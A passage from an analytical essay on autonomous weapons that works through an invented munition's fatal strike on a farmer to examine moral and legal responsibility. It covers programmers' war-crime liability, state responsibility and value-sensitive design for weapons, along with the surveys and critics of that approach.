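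Some philosophers suggest that a willing person could agree beforehand to take responsibility for whatever an unpredictable weapon does. That would guarantee someone to hold to account, and might make that person careful. But a general who volunteers to take the blame for the farmer's death doesn't learn anything about tracks by doing so. If he can't change the training data or forbid launches over farmland, he has accepted blame without gaining control over what the weapon attacks.

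Miller still does not think the invented munition would be acceptable. He thinks states should prohibit lethal weapons that no human can override, and he allows supervised autonomous weapons only in restricted conditions. His account of shared responsibility therefore works best where a commander or operator can still intervene. He writes mainly about the use of weapons and says less about how far designers' responsibility extends.

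### Writing the decisions down

New duties are of little use if the officer checking the region can't find out what the engineer knew. Decision records could help. In 2024 a research group of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, published *A Framework for Human Decision Making*, which covers the decisions people make over the whole life of a military system. Australia's government already describes its control of weapons in stages, from law and design through testing and pre-deployment to the decision to use them, with an auditable trail of decisions.

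A record containing only "threshold set at 0.80" would help investigators after the farmer's death but wouldn't have prevented it. To prevent it, the record would have to include the assumptions behind each decision. The engineer might have written, "Scores depend heavily on tracks. I assume the training pictures include tracked farm machinery." Whoever assembled the pictures could then have told her within a day that they didn't. But people don't always notice their assumptions, and an engineer who knows that lawyers may read her entries has a reason to keep them vague. A useful note can also get lost among ten thousand others.

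Somebody therefore has to turn the record into something the commander will use. Kate Devitt's *Meaningful human command* proposes an advance control directive that could do this. Devitt borrows the idea from the advance care directive, in which a patient decides what doctors may do if she later can't speak for herself. Before sending out an autonomous weapon, a commander would work through simulated missions with lawyers, technical experts and experienced officers. They would slow down operations too fast for a person to follow and speed up ones too dull to hold anyone's attention. The commander would then state in a signed document what the weapon may do.

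Devitt lists nine things the document might contain, including the weapon's vulnerabilities, the terrain and weather in which the army can rely on it, the missions it covers and the commander's own attitude to risk. One item separates functions the manufacturer designed from behaviour the commander authorised, which matters particularly for the problem of many hands. If the munition's directive made the manufacturer responsible for recognising vehicles and the commander responsible for choosing the valley, each would know what she had to answer for. The directive should also state who has to check that the two fit together, because that is where the four people failed.

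A patient's consent to treatment isn't valid if her doctors misled her. Similarly, Devitt argues that a commander who gets only part of the relevant information can't be morally responsible for what she signs. So if the manufacturer had tested the effect of tracks and kept the results from the commander, her signature wouldn't transfer the responsibility to her.

Medicine is also a discouraging precedent for planning decisions in advance. Devitt reports much evidence that advance care directives have failed to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness changes quickly and people struggle to discuss every situation that might arise. War is at least as unpredictable. But she points out that a machine, unlike a patient, won't change its mind, and that its users can limit what it does, so planning might work for some tasks. Her less controversial examples include robots searching tunnels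 for trapped miners and torpedoes sent to disable a ship.

In the valley, a directive would have helped only if somebody had included a crawler tractor in the simulation. The commander had seen the tractors all week and was the most likely person to ask for one, so she would have had to be involved while the engineers could still retrain the classifier. Devitt wants commanders to take part in a weapon's development for a similar reason, so that they can influence its limits and safeguards well before anyone uses it. But this commander's battery might reach the valley years after the engineers had finished, and she might then have a day to read and sign the results of somebody else's simulation.

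## When a programmer could be guilty of a war crime

If the battery commander deliberately sent her munition to kill farmers, a court could convict her of a war crime. It is much less clear whether a court could convict a programmer who wrote the munition's software, however much the programmer's work affected the strike. A prosecutor would have to prove that the programmer committed a prohibited act with a guilty mind, that the act caused the attack or the harm, and that the act was linked to an armed conflict.

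Whether a programmer could be guilty also depends on the court. The International Criminal Court (ICC) applies the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created it. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a temporary UN court for the wars there in the 1990s, accepted a lower standard for the guilty mind than the Rome Statute does. The ICTY has closed, but lawyers still rely on its judgments.

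### An act in peacetime

Marta Bo's *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024) compares the programmers of autonomous weapons with those of self-driving cars. The most likely charge against a weapon's programmer is attacking civilians. Courts have read this crime to include indiscriminate attacks, which strike military targets and civilians without distinction. Additional Protocol I requires that the attack cause death or serious injury, while the Rome Statute requires only that someone direct an attack against civilians. If a munition dived on a farmhand's tractor and the farmhand escaped unhurt, the strike might still be a crime under the Statute but not under the Protocol.

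Programmers don't normally launch attacks, but the Statute also covers a person who commits a crime "through another person", even if that other person is innocent. Winter (2021), in *The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons*, compares such a programmer to a puppet master and soldiers who know nothing about the code to puppets. Writing software could therefore be part of the prohibited act.

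The link to a war is harder to establish. The conduct must take place in the context of an armed conflict and be associated with it, but the munition's software was finished two years before anyone launched it. Bo replies that programmers may write or upgrade software during a conflict, which would clearly cover the engineer who retrains the classifier on Tuesday for a launch on Wednesday. Bo also argues that a programmer's control continues after the programming is done, when its effects appear on the battlefield. That is less convincing, because only the effects of her decisions continue after handover, and she may no longer be able to change them. A prosecutor could argue more simply that the prohibited conduct is the attack, which happens during the war, and that the programmer brought it about by programming the weapon.

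A programmer probably commits no war crime if no war follows. Winter notes that conspiring to commit war crimes, unlike conspiring to commit genocide, isn't itself a crime under international law. A programmer who secretly added school buses to the target classes of a munition that nobody fired might go to prison under her own country's law, but not for a war crime.

### Causing an attack that somebody else launches

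Under the everyday test of causation, even the labeller and the farmer who parked his tractor helped cause the farmhand's death. Criminal law narrows that test in several ways, and Bo looks for a narrower version that suits software.

Under the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, causation depends on whether the harm fell within the risk that the accused knew about or should have known about. Under some German theories, it depends on whether she created or increased an unlawful risk of the kind the law was meant to prevent. Other writers limit causation to dangers that a person's own role gives her the power to avoid. Bo combines these ideas and argues that a programmer legally causes an unlawful attack if she could understand and foresee the risk and if preventing it was among her "functional obligations", roughly the duties of her job.

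Under this test, programmers are not responsible for many of the things that can go wrong. Bo thinks that labellers' mistakes may be attributable to somebody, but not to a programmer who couldn't foresee them. The same goes for failed communications and unexpected changes in enemy tactics. If an enemy tampers with the weapon's inputs, the programmer's responsibility depends on whether she could have foreseen that kind of attack and protected the weapon against it.

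The job limit is fair to individuals but creates a problem in an organisation that divides the work badly. The engineer who found that the munition's scores depended on tracks could foresee a danger to tracked farm machinery. But if her contract made somebody else responsible for the training pictures, she could say that the danger was outside her job, and that person could say that nobody had mentioned tracks. A company could define everyone's duties so narrowly that no one was responsible for the risk.

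Bo doesn't discuss the commander's launch as a separate link in the causal chain, but one of the theories in the chapter suggests how to treat it. Under that theory, whether an intervening event breaks the chain depends on whether it happened by chance or was connected to the accused's own act. The programmer was preparing for the commander's launch, so it shouldn't break the chain. The answer might change if the programmer had warned the army in writing never to use the munition over farmland and the commander did so anyway, because under German law a result might not be attributed to someone when another person's voluntary risk-taking intervened. An honest warning would therefore be a programmer's best defence on causation, but a warning that left out crawler tractors would help her little if the munition hit one.

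### Where the control goes

Bo then connects causation to meaningful human control. Programmers decide how a weapon perceives and reacts to its surroundings and how its software encodes the law of war. They may also update its target parameters before or during an operation, in which case a court would ask what they could foresee about that particular attack when they made the update. Bo turns tracing, the moral condition that somebody must understand the system and its possible effects, into a legal test of whether the programmer could foresee the risk, within the limits of her duties. Meaningful human control would thus help courts trace guilt to the right person.

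In *Mind the Gap* (2014), Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack had already argued, in a sentence Winter quotes, that the more autonomously a weapon operates, the less control the operator in the field has and the more the software's developers have. Bo also credits them with the claim that developers can control specific behaviour and effects, as well as a general range of behaviour. But McFarland and McCormack warned that existing statutes and case law might make it very hard to hold developers liable. Bo tries to remove one of the obstacles by redefining causation.

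Control can disappear instead of moving from one group to another. A commander who can't see or recall her munition has lost some control, but an engineer hasn't necessarily gained it. For example, nobody controlled whether the munition would attack crawler tractors. Bo's test allows for this better than the quoted sentence does, because a programmer who couldn't foresee a risk doesn't count as having controlled it.

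Under Bo's account, a prosecutor who proved that a programmer caused an attack would still have to prove what the programmer intended or knew, which is the hardest element of the crime.

### Three programmers and their states of mind

The first programmer deliberately trains the munition to attack school buses because she wants to kill enemy civilians. If the army then uses it in a war and it attacks a bus, she is guilty under both the Rome Statute and the ICTY's standard, even though the commander knew nothing. In a SIPRI report, *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) likewise conclude that a court could hold people criminally responsible for developing a weapon with the intent to attack protected people or objects. Winter thinks such cases will be rare, because programmers have little motive and their colleagues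 would probably notice.

A more realistic programmer includes civilian vehicles for a military reason. The enemy carries ammunition in ordinary lorries, so she adds them to the target classes. She wants to destroy the ammunition, but she knows that most lorries carry something else. Adding them may do little harm if the army uses the weapon only against convoys that scouts have identified as military. But if she knows that the army will use it on public roads, she has helped build a weapon that attacks soldiers and civilians without distinction, and it becomes much harder for her to say that she didn't intend the civilian strikes.

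The second programmer tests the classifier on crawler tractors and finds that it flags 30% of them. She leaves this out of her report because her company needs the sale. The munition later kills a farmer, which she never wanted.

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), this excludes people who foresaw a possible harm and accepted the risk, and the ICC reaffirmed this strict reading in the *Katanga* case. Bo says this reading is debated. The text better supports it, because it refers to awareness that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events", not just that it might.

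A 30% chance of hitting one tractor is only a risk. But if the army's munitions examine 100 crawler tractors, each with a separate 30% chance of being flagged, the chance that none is flagged is 0.7 to the 100th power, which is practically zero. The prosecutor could still argue that if the programmer knew the army planned to use the munition in such a valley, she knew it would attack some farmer's tractor, though she couldn't know whose.

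Her lawyer would answer that the crime is *directing* an attack against civilians, and that the munition was targeting guns. The prosecutor might then charge her with the separate crime of launching an attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm. Bo and colleagues think that developers could be criminally responsible on this basis too. But to be guilty, she would need to have known roughly how many farmers the munitions would kill for each gun, and how much the guns mattered to the army. Few programmers would know that much, so she would probably not be convicted under the Statute.

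She would be much more likely to be convicted under the ICTY's standard. Bo reports that the tribunal accepted recklessness as sufficient for an indiscriminate attack under Additional Protocol I. A reckless person knows about a substantial risk and goes ahead anyway, as this programmer did when she delivered the software without the test result.

Her silence is a separate issue, because criminal law rarely punishes people for failing to act. Bo explains that programmers can cause harm by omission when they have a legal duty to prevent it. The woman did more than stay silent, since she wrote the misleading report, but a colleague who heard about the result over lunch and told nobody might have had no duty to speak. In either case, the prosecutor would have to show what would have happened if the army had known, and a commander under shellfire might have launched anyway.

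The third programmer makes an honest mistake. He tests thousands of vehicles, never thinks of crawler tractors, and would have corrected the fault if anyone had pointed it out. He is not guilty under either standard. At most he was negligent, meaning he should have seen the risk but didn't, and Bo writes that negligence can't make a programmer criminally responsible for incidents in war. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, expects autonomous weapons to sink a cruise ship or shoot down a passenger jet without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. Crootof argues that nobody can or should be criminally liable in such a case.

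A programmer of self-driving cars could be convicted for the same kind of mistake, because many countries punish negligent homicide. In practice, though, prosecutors may charge someone else. In the nearest real case that Bo describes, a test car using Uber's self-driving technology killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Accident investigators found failings by both Uber and the safety driver, who was allegedly watching television on a phone. Prosecutors charged the driver, but the authorities dropped the criminal investigation of the company. Bo sees this as typical of a tendency to hold users responsible and overlook developers.

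Proving the case would be a further obstacle, even against the second programmer. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* considers proving developers' intent or negligence highly problematic because their algorithms are so hard to interpret. This difficulty applies less to what the programmer knew than to what the classifier had learned, since a test result and a report that omits it are ordinary documents. Bo and colleagues add that digital logs might help investigators trace a strike back to particular people.

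### Helping with somebody else's crime

A programmer who didn't commit a crime herself may still have helped someone who did. The Rome Statute covers anyone who "aids, abets or otherwise assists" in a crime, including by providing the means. Engineers build the weapons, so this looks like the obvious charge against them.

But the same sentence of Article 25 limits the rule to people who help "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. An engineer might read that an army is using the munition to kill farmers and drive their families out of a valley. She knows that her next software update will help the army kill civilians, but she delivers it because that is what her company is paid to do. On a strict reading of the Statute, she is not guilty of aiding the crime, because her purpose is to fulfil a contract.

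According to Winter, McFarland and McCormack assumed that developers could be liable in the same way as the suppliers of Zyklon B, the gas the Nazis used in their death camps. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg convicted the supply firm's owner and his deputy, who knew what the gas was for, and acquitted a technician who had no influence over the deliveries.

Winter thinks the comparison fails for programmers because the ICTY's 1999 *Tadić* judgment described an aider as someone whose acts are "specifically directed" at assisting a particular crime. In 2014, however, the tribunal's appeal judges rejected specific direction as a requirement, so that knowingly giving substantial help was enough. By that later standard, the engineer who sends the update would be at serious risk of conviction.

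Neither version covers the second programmer if the commander honestly relied on a false test report. The commander then committed no crime, and a person can only aid a crime that somebody commits.

Winter's own solution is joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine that the ICTY developed for crimes committed by groups. Under its broadest form, a member of a group with a shared criminal plan can be guilty of a crime outside the plan if that crime was a natural and foreseeable consequence of the plan and the member knew it might happen but carried on. Winter thinks this could cover programmers who work for armed forces or defence contractors, but probably not those who write general commercial software.

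The doctrine would help convict an engineer who joined the plan to expel the farmers and foresaw that the munition would kill some of them. It wouldn't help in the ordinary case, where an army buys a munition to destroy guns, because that plan is lawful. The shared plan must itself involve a crime, and Winter accepts that a lawful plan that goes wrong is not enough. The ICC also doesn't accept this form of the doctrine.

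### When only the state is responsible

States can be responsible for violations even when no individual is guilty. Bo and colleagues explain that a state is responsible for breaching any rule of the law of war that binds it, while individuals are criminally responsible only for serious violations that count as war crimes. A state can be responsible even if nobody intended harm, unless the rule it broke requires intent. It must stop any continuing violation and make full reparation for the injury, and it may have to guarantee that the violation won't happen again.

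State responsibility can arise earlier in a weapon's development than criminal responsibility, because some of a state's duties apply in peacetime. They include training soldiers in the law and, for parties to Additional Protocol I, reviewing new weapons. Some rules can be breached without causing any damage, so a party that adopted a munition without a legal review would break the Protocol even if no war followed. But there are few agreed standards for these reviews, so it is hard to prove that a government did one badly, for example by never asking which farm vehicles appeared in the pictures used to train the munition's software.

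Responsibility for the strike itself is more contested. The law forbids making civilians the object of an attack, and some lawyers think this rule covers only deliberate attacks. Others think it can cover negligent ones, or that some reckless attacks break the ban on indiscriminate attacks. The United States told the GGE that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or equipment malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland argued that states remain legally responsible for unlawful acts and harm caused by their autonomous weapons, including when these result from malfunctions or unexpected outcomes.

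The American position fits a broken fin or a failed battery better than the strike on the crawler tractor, where no equipment malfunctioned. Calling that strike an accident would treat the missing pictures as bad luck, although a state could have found the gap by testing the munition on local vehicles. Bo and colleagues suggest that engineers could list possible failures during development and sort them into categories such as "accident" and "error", but the list would help with crawler tractors only if someone had thought to include them.

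If a private contractor built the munition, a claimant might also have to show that the contractor was acting for the state before holding the state responsible for the engineers' conduct. The state is responsible for the army's decisions to buy and launch the munition in any case. Crootof would go further and hold states liable for serious violations as "war torts", by analogy with civil claims for damage. Under either approach, the farmer's family might receive compensation without any court deciding which engineer made the mistake.

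Some of this problem predates autonomous weapons. In *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), Bo acknowledges that people already go unpunished for many mistakes in conventional targeting, but argues that no one should accept this as inevitable.

### Control without guilt

Suppose the engineer knew how often the munition would attack wheeled tractors and could have changed it, and the army approved the rate. She controlled the rate, but she would almost certainly not be guilty of a war crime if one of the strikes killed a farmhand. She didn't intend to attack civilians, and a court might find the army's launch lawful.

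Guilt can also depend on facts unrelated to control. If the same munition, with the same settings, struck the same farmyard during a peacetime exercise, the engineer would have had just as much influence over the strike, but it would not be a war crime because there would be no armed conflict. Two engineers might also choose the same threshold, one hoping that the munition will hit farmers and the other hoping that it won't. They would have equal control over the weapon, but only the first could be guilty of attacking civilians.

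The absence of guilt therefore proves little about control unless the person was not guilty because they lacked control, as with the technician in Hamburg. Convictions are not reliable evidence of control either, since a person can be guilty of aiding an attack that they had no power to direct or stop.

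## Value-sensitive design for weapons and its critics

Value-sensitive design is meant to influence the choices of a weapon's builders while they are still building it, whereas a court looks at what they knew and wanted only after the weapon has killed someone. Designers find out what matters to the people a technology will affect and turn it into requirements that engineers have to meet. Anyone who thinks design choices can amount to human control needs to explain how to make those choices well, and value-sensitive design is the main proposal for weapons.

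The information scientist Batya Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn developed value-sensitive design in the 1990s for computer systems. They wanted designers to think about values while they could still change the product. An early paper, *Value Sensitive Design*, places the approach alongside computer ethics, which clarifies the values at stake in computing, and social informatics, which analyses technologies already in use. Friedman and her colleagues define a value loosely, as whatever a person or group considers important in life. Their list includes human welfare, privacy, accountability, courtesy and calmness.

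### Turning accountability into a radio message

Designers who use the method move back and forth between three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual investigation, they work out whom the technology affects and which values are at stake. Direct stakeholders use the technology, and indirect stakeholders are affected by others' use of it. For the invented munition, the battery commander is a direct stakeholder, while the farmers, the refugees, the patients in the clinic and the enemy's gun crews are indirect ones. In the empirical investigation, the designers question or observe these people to learn how they rank conflicting values. In the technical investigation, the designers examine which features of a device support or hinder those values.

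The method's website, *About VSD*, also distinguishes the designers' values from those of the stakeholders and from those the technology explicitly supports. The munition's engineer may be proud of a high hit rate. Among the stakeholders, the commander wants the guns destroyed before they shell her troops again, and the farmer wants to get through the harvest alive. The value the munition explicitly supports is the precision advertised in its sales brochure.

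*Building a "-Sensitive Design" Methodology from Political Philosophies or Ideologies* (2026) points out that Friedman and Kahn did not give a concrete procedure for turning a value into something an engineer can build. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel supplied one, the value hierarchy. It has values at the top, then norms, which are goals the technology should achieve or limits it should respect, and then design requirements. Each norm should be an appropriate and sufficient response to its value. The steps between levels don't follow by logic, so people can dispute any of them. Reading the hierarchy from the bottom up shows the reason for each requirement.

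In *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons*, Verdiesen (2017) takes accountability as an example and translates it into two norms, transparent decision-making and insight into the algorithm. The weapon would therefore need to display its decision tree, its estimates of collateral damage for different attacks, and its sensor images. It would also need a screen showing the algorithm in readable form, and a way to download any changes the software had made through learning, so that a war crimes tribunal could study them.

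Several of these requirements don't suit the munition. Its classifier has no decision tree to read, and the explosion would destroy any screen or recorder on board, so the munition has to send out its record before it strikes. The norm might be that after every strike an investigator can find out what the munition detected, why it attacked, and who chose its settings. The design requirement would be a short radio message at the start of the dive, containing an infrared picture, the score, the threshold, the position, the time and the software version. A computer at the battery would store the message where the crew couldn't alter it, with the names of the commander who launched and the engineer who approved that version.

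Suppose the picture has 640 by 512 pixels at 8 bits each, about 2.6 million bits in total. Compressed to a tenth of that size and sent at 100,000 bits per second, it takes 2.6 seconds to arrive. A munition diving from 500 metres at 50 metres per second takes ten seconds to reach the ground, so there is time to send it.

The engineer then has to decide what happens if the enemy jams the radio. If the munition attacks anyway, it leaves no record in the places where the enemy is best equipped, which may also be where most mistakes happen. If it breaks off, anyone with a cheap jammer can protect a gun. The hierarchy doesn't settle which she should choose, but using it can require her to write down her choice and her reason, so that an officer or a lawyer can challenge them. Van de Poel thinks this openness matters especially when design affects people other than the designers, and calls it a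 minimal condition in a democratic society.

The requirement is also insufficient as it stands, because a stored picture doesn't make anybody accountable unless somebody has to look at it. The army would have to give an officer that duty. Friedman and her colleagues accept that designers have to work on such arrangements as well as on the device.

### Studies of weapons

Mary Cummings (2006), in *Integrating ethics in design through the value-sensitive design approach*, applied the method to the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that its operators can redirect in flight, as an example for engineering teachers and practising designers. According to Verdiesen's summary, Cummings took accountability, informed consent and human welfare from Friedman and Kahn's list of values, and put human welfare first because engineers are responsible for the health and safety of the public. She made human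 welfare more specific with two principles from the law of war, proportionality and discrimination between combatants and civilians.

Borrowing from the law is a sensible way to make a vague value precise. But a Tomahawk operator can still change the target after launch, so a designer can serve proportionality by showing the operator better information. No one can use such information once the autonomous munition is in the air, so the two legal principles would have to shape its builders' choice of target classes and the commander's decision to launch.

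Verdiesen, a Dutch army officer, concentrated on the empirical investigation because the debate about autonomous weapons contained many strong opinions but little evidence about what people value. The research began with an online survey and interviews with six experts, followed by an experiment with 239 military and civilian staff of the Dutch Ministry of Defence. Each participant read one of three versions of a scenario, all with the same actions and outcome. In the first, a person operated a drone. In the second, the weapon was autonomous. In the third, the weapon was autonomous and was described as able to plan and set its own goals.

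Respondents trusted the human-operated drone more, had more confidence in it and supported its actions more. They also thought it showed more respect for human dignity, and the autonomous weapons made them more anxious, but they judged the actions equally fair. Military staff attributed more agency, such as thought and goal-setting, to the plain autonomous weapon than to the human-operated drone, although Verdiesen had expected them to see an autonomous weapon as a tool like any other.

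The comparison is not fully reliable, because 32 more people answered the version with the plain autonomous weapon than the one with the human operator. Some may have dropped out when they found an ordinary drone in a survey about autonomous weapons. Verdiesen also studied only the two groups she could reach, did not fully analyze who would be affected, and did not design a weapon.

Designers would find the result on dignity hard to address. The versions differed only in who or what was acting, so a better camera or stricter threshold would not have answered the respondents' concern. They preferred a human operator, and a weapon with one is no longer autonomous.

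Verdiesen later worked with Virginia Dignum on value deliberation, in which groups discuss a detailed scenario and the values behind their judgements. In a primer on value-sensitive design for autonomous weapons, Boshuijzen-van Burken (2023) praises the realistic detail of these scenarios but points out that the two groups included no lay people. The participants' military experience or expert knowledge probably affected which values they named.

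She raises a related doubt about the published version of the earlier experiment. In its scenario, a fast car approaches behind a mountain range, and the weapon identifies it as carrying weapons and an insurgent. Soldiers who have served abroad may feel threatened by this, while other Dutch people may think of somewhere remote. She adds that several of the nine "values" in that research, such as anxiety and blame, aren't really values.

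### Asking the Australian public

Boshuijzen-van Burken's own project tried to reach people outside the profession. In *Value Sensitive Design Meets Participatory Value Evaluation for Autonomous Systems in Defence*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Spruit and colleagues (2023) describe the preparation. They interviewed seven people from industry, non-governmental organisations and universities. They then held a two-hour online session with 17 participants, including engineers, lawyers and ethicists, who went by the names of fruits and animals so that nobody's rank or personality would dominate.

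The participants named 51 values that might matter for autonomous systems. For a drone that drops bombs, they suggested logging its decisions, signaling a human before it attacks, designating a person to answer for the outcome, and releasing videos for outsiders to review. They saw a tension between having a human approve attacks and responding quickly, which they attributed mainly to distrust of the machines' abilities.

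The team then designed an online survey in which members of the public used a limited budget to choose improvements to two systems, a submarine that clears mines and the bombing drone. The method, participatory value evaluation, makes people give up some things they value to get others, whereas in an ordinary survey they can call everything important.

The survey of 1,980 Australians ran from March to May 2023. When asked directly about autonomous systems that can select and attack targets, 54% supported them and 33% did not. In the design tasks, participants' budget covered about a quarter of the available options. The drone had a record of striking its intended target in 98% of cases. For this drone, 40% of participants bought video recordings of the bombings, 39% an emergency communication system, 32% extra battery power and 28% human-assisted decisions. Only 10% paid for drones that could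 work together as a swarm.

The submarine would detonate a mine on its own if it was 99% sure. Of the participants, 31% left it fully autonomous, 61% required it to ask permission when it was less than 99% sure, 6% required it to ask every time, and 1% also wanted hourly monitoring. Many explained that mistakes deep under water would endanger few people, whereas a drone would carry bombs over places where people live.

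The researchers concluded that a focus on human control might overlook other things the public cares about, such as reliability and being able to check what a system did. That is fair, but the 28% depends on what human-assisted decisions cost and which other options competed for the money. The share would probably have been higher if those decisions had been free, and a real army doesn't face the same prices. The 98% record would also hold only in places like those where it was measured, and the participants couldn't tell how far it might fall elsewhere.

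The researchers had offered video recordings mainly as a way to provide accountability, but participants rarely gave that reason in their written explanations. They wanted the recordings to settle disputes about what the drone had hit, or to improve the drone. If the munition's radio message were put to a similar vote, most people might support it without caring whether anyone was held accountable for a strike.

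The team considered serving members of the Australian forces important stakeholders, but university ethics rules kept them out of the project. *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* partly fills this gap by reporting the views of future Australian officers. Earlier opinion studies had concentrated on civilians, mainly Americans. Cadets' views matter to designers because cadets may one day have to launch these weapons. A commander who distrusts a weapon may not use it, while one who trusts it too much may not ask whether it could mistake a tractor for a target.

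These studies show what some groups say they value, but not that value-sensitive design produces better weapons. For her primer, Boshuijzen-van Burken looked for accounts of anyone taking an autonomous system through all three investigations to a finished design, and found none. She suggests that academics seldom take part in real design work, and that engineers who follow the method may not publish.

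### Moral values and mere wishes

Some critics think the method goes wrong in its first step, the conceptual investigation. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argues that designers who collect values from stakeholders can't tell "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes and whims" (quoted in *Design Patterns for the Common Good*, 2025). A survey can't establish that people ought to get what they want.

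Suppose the munition's designers consult a thousand citizens of the country buying it, and most of them understandably want to protect their own soldiers above all. If the designers build in that preference, they might lower the threshold so that fewer guns escape, and farmers in another country would bear the risk. Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren warn more generally that a method without ethical commitments of its own can serve the majority of stakeholders while severely harming a minority.

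Jacobs and Huldtgren want designers to adopt an explicit ethical theory, and several people have tried to provide one. In capability-sensitive design, Jacobs combines value-sensitive design with Martha Nussbaum's theory, which judges arrangements by what people are able to do and be. *Building a "-Sensitive Design" Methodology from Political Philosophies or Ideologies* proposes a general way to build a design method on a political philosophy. *Design Patterns for the Common Good* draws on virtue ethics, and reports that Wessel Reijers and Bert Gordijn had already drawn on it, using military drones as their example. They considered the human arrangements around the drones rather than the design of the drones themselves.

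An explicit theory would protect the farmers from being outvoted. But it would also have to cover the enemy gun crew, and life is the first capability on Nussbaum's list. A designer who applies that theory needs an account of when killing is justified before she can write any requirements.

Boshuijzen-van Burken thinks that designers and ethicists can work together without sharing the same theory, provided they are open about their assumptions. She relies on Jacobs and Huldtgren's own point that people from different fields mainly need to agree on practical decisions. A pacifist and an artillery officer could probably agree that the munition should not attack tractors, but they would be less likely to agree on how many tractors it may hit for each gun.

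### From agreed values to different weapons

The technical investigation raises a different problem, because people who agree on a value may disagree about what to build. Value-sensitive design is the most mature approach to putting human values into software, according to *Designing Value-Based Platforms* (2026), and the IEEE published a related standard in 2021. But the paper describes turning abstract values into concrete requirements as still difficult, and cites a systematic review that found only two studies of that step.

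The rifle's safety catch, one of Boshuijzen-van Burken's examples, shows why this is hard even for a simple device. On some rifles, a soldier has to move a separate lever from "safe" before firing. Some pistols instead have a safety built into the trigger, which prevents accidental shots without requiring a separate movement. This makes the weapon quicker to use, which helps its owner but removes a short delay that might have saved the person it is aimed at. Designers choosing between the two mechanisms therefore have to decide whose safety to put first.

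A munition's threshold is similar, since any setting implies how many wrong strikes are acceptable for each hit. Boshuijzen-van Burken counts thresholds, the number and kind of sensors, and even battery life among the ethical choices in a weapon. She therefore criticises Umbrello, who defends value-sensitive design as a way to build stakeholders' values into autonomous weapons. He and his colleagues call a weapon ethical if it functions within the law of war and its army's rules of engagement. She agrees that the law is a minimum, but thinks they underestimate how hard it is to turn it into software. Their definition also seems to make the weapon neutral until somebody programs the rules into it.

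Van de Poel and the philosopher Peter Kroes concede that nobody can measure objectively how well a device realises a value, since choosing what to measure is itself a value judgement. They advise designers to support each choice with legal definitions, existing standards and earlier experience. Supporters' most encouraging example is privacy. Jaap-Henk Hoepman turned that abstract value into a set of design strategies, which others divided into specific tactics that fit European data protection law. But privacy had a detailed statute, whereas states' military manuals use only phrases such as "reasonable certainty" to describe how certain an attacker must be.

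Conflicts between values are less of a problem for the method than they first appear. Jeroen van den Hoven and colleagues use the term "moral overload" for situations where designers can't satisfy every value at once, and think it can drive innovation. The munition's engineers might find a way to send the picture in a burst too short for the enemy to locate the munition, which would allow accountability without giving up concealment. Some conflicts, such as the trade-off between missed guns and wrong strikes when setting the threshold, have no such solution.

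### The same value in different armies

National differences affect both the conceptual step and the technical one. Friedman and Kahn's approach assumes that some values are universal and that cultures differ in how they express them. Even if that is true, two armies can put "accountability" at the top of their value hierarchies and build different munitions. One munition might send the picture to the commander's superior, who decides whether to investigate, while the other might store it for an independent court. Both governments could truthfully tell a diplomatic conference that their weapons have accountability built in.

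Even close allies such as Australia, Britain and the United States train their soldiers differently in the use of force and have different legal requirements for testing new weapons. If an Australian battery buys the munition from an American company, it also adopts American decisions on questions that its own lawyers may never have seen. Customers in other regions likewise adopt Russian or Chinese decisions when they buy those countries' weapons. Services within one country may also disagree, because a navy that operates over open water has less reason than an army to consider tractors.

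In 2017, an IEEE committee accepted these differences and concluded that each society should feel free to design autonomous systems according to its preferred ethical theory. That works for a device that stays in the society that designed it, but a munition usually strikes somewhere else, so the farmers are subject to the ethics of the army that launches it.

Defenders of the method have a better answer, which is that each army could publish its value hierarchy. Its allies and customers could then see where their own differ and ask for changes before they bought, without needing a universal list of values. But armies have reason not to publish, because a requirement such as "break off if the radio is jammed" would tell the enemy how to defeat the weapon.

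### People the designers cannot ask

Secrecy affects the empirical investigation most. Boshuijzen-van Burken expects security restrictions to prevent outsiders from engaging meaningfully with the technical details. Competing companies will also protect their designs, and military staff and campaigners may avoid each other for fear of unfavourable labels. Military procurement is also slow, so the people who did the first round of consultation may have moved to other jobs by the time the designers need a second.

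She suggests discussing hypothetical weapons, or talking to different groups separately so that classified information doesn't pass between them. Designers can also find values in public debates, on social media and in the published principles of bodies such as NATO. A farmer can explain which vehicles people drive in his valley without knowing a munition's range or radio frequency. Hypothetical cases work less well for thresholds, since nobody can judge whether an error rate is acceptable without knowing what it is.

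Secrecy doesn't explain why the people most likely to be hit are missing from the research. The Australian team started with a procedure that puts the concerns of affected people ahead of those of people involved in the project, and it counted citizens of hostile nations among the affected. But the study's participants were Australians and a few representatives of the international community. A survey of the Australian public can show what Australians would let a drone do on their behalf, but it can't replace the views of people who live under its flight path.

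Umbrello argued that value-sensitive design could make autonomous weapons more socially acceptable, and proposed including mainly military stakeholders. Boshuijzen-van Burken thinks this choice of stakeholders weakens the claim about acceptability. Aiming for public acceptance also gives designers little reason to consult people who will never vote in the country that uses the weapon. The method's own definition of indirect stakeholders includes these people, so designers who leave them out fail to apply it.

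Designers could consult people with experience of war. People who have fled a war are often willing to describe it, and relief organisations know which vehicles carry the wounded and how families travel at night. Former soldiers could explain how crews in their army try to surrender. But designers cannot ask the enemy's current gun crews, who have the largest stake.

### Whether to build it at all

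Critics who think autonomous weapons are wrong in themselves object before the first investigation begins. Boshuijzen-van Burken openly assumes the contrary, that using weapons, including autonomous ones, isn't evil in itself if states use them lawfully to promote justice, and she acknowledges that others dispute this. The assumption is reasonable for a paper on design, but it limits the possible results, because a hierarchy that starts from a munition and works down to its features cannot lead to the conclusion that nobody should make the munition.

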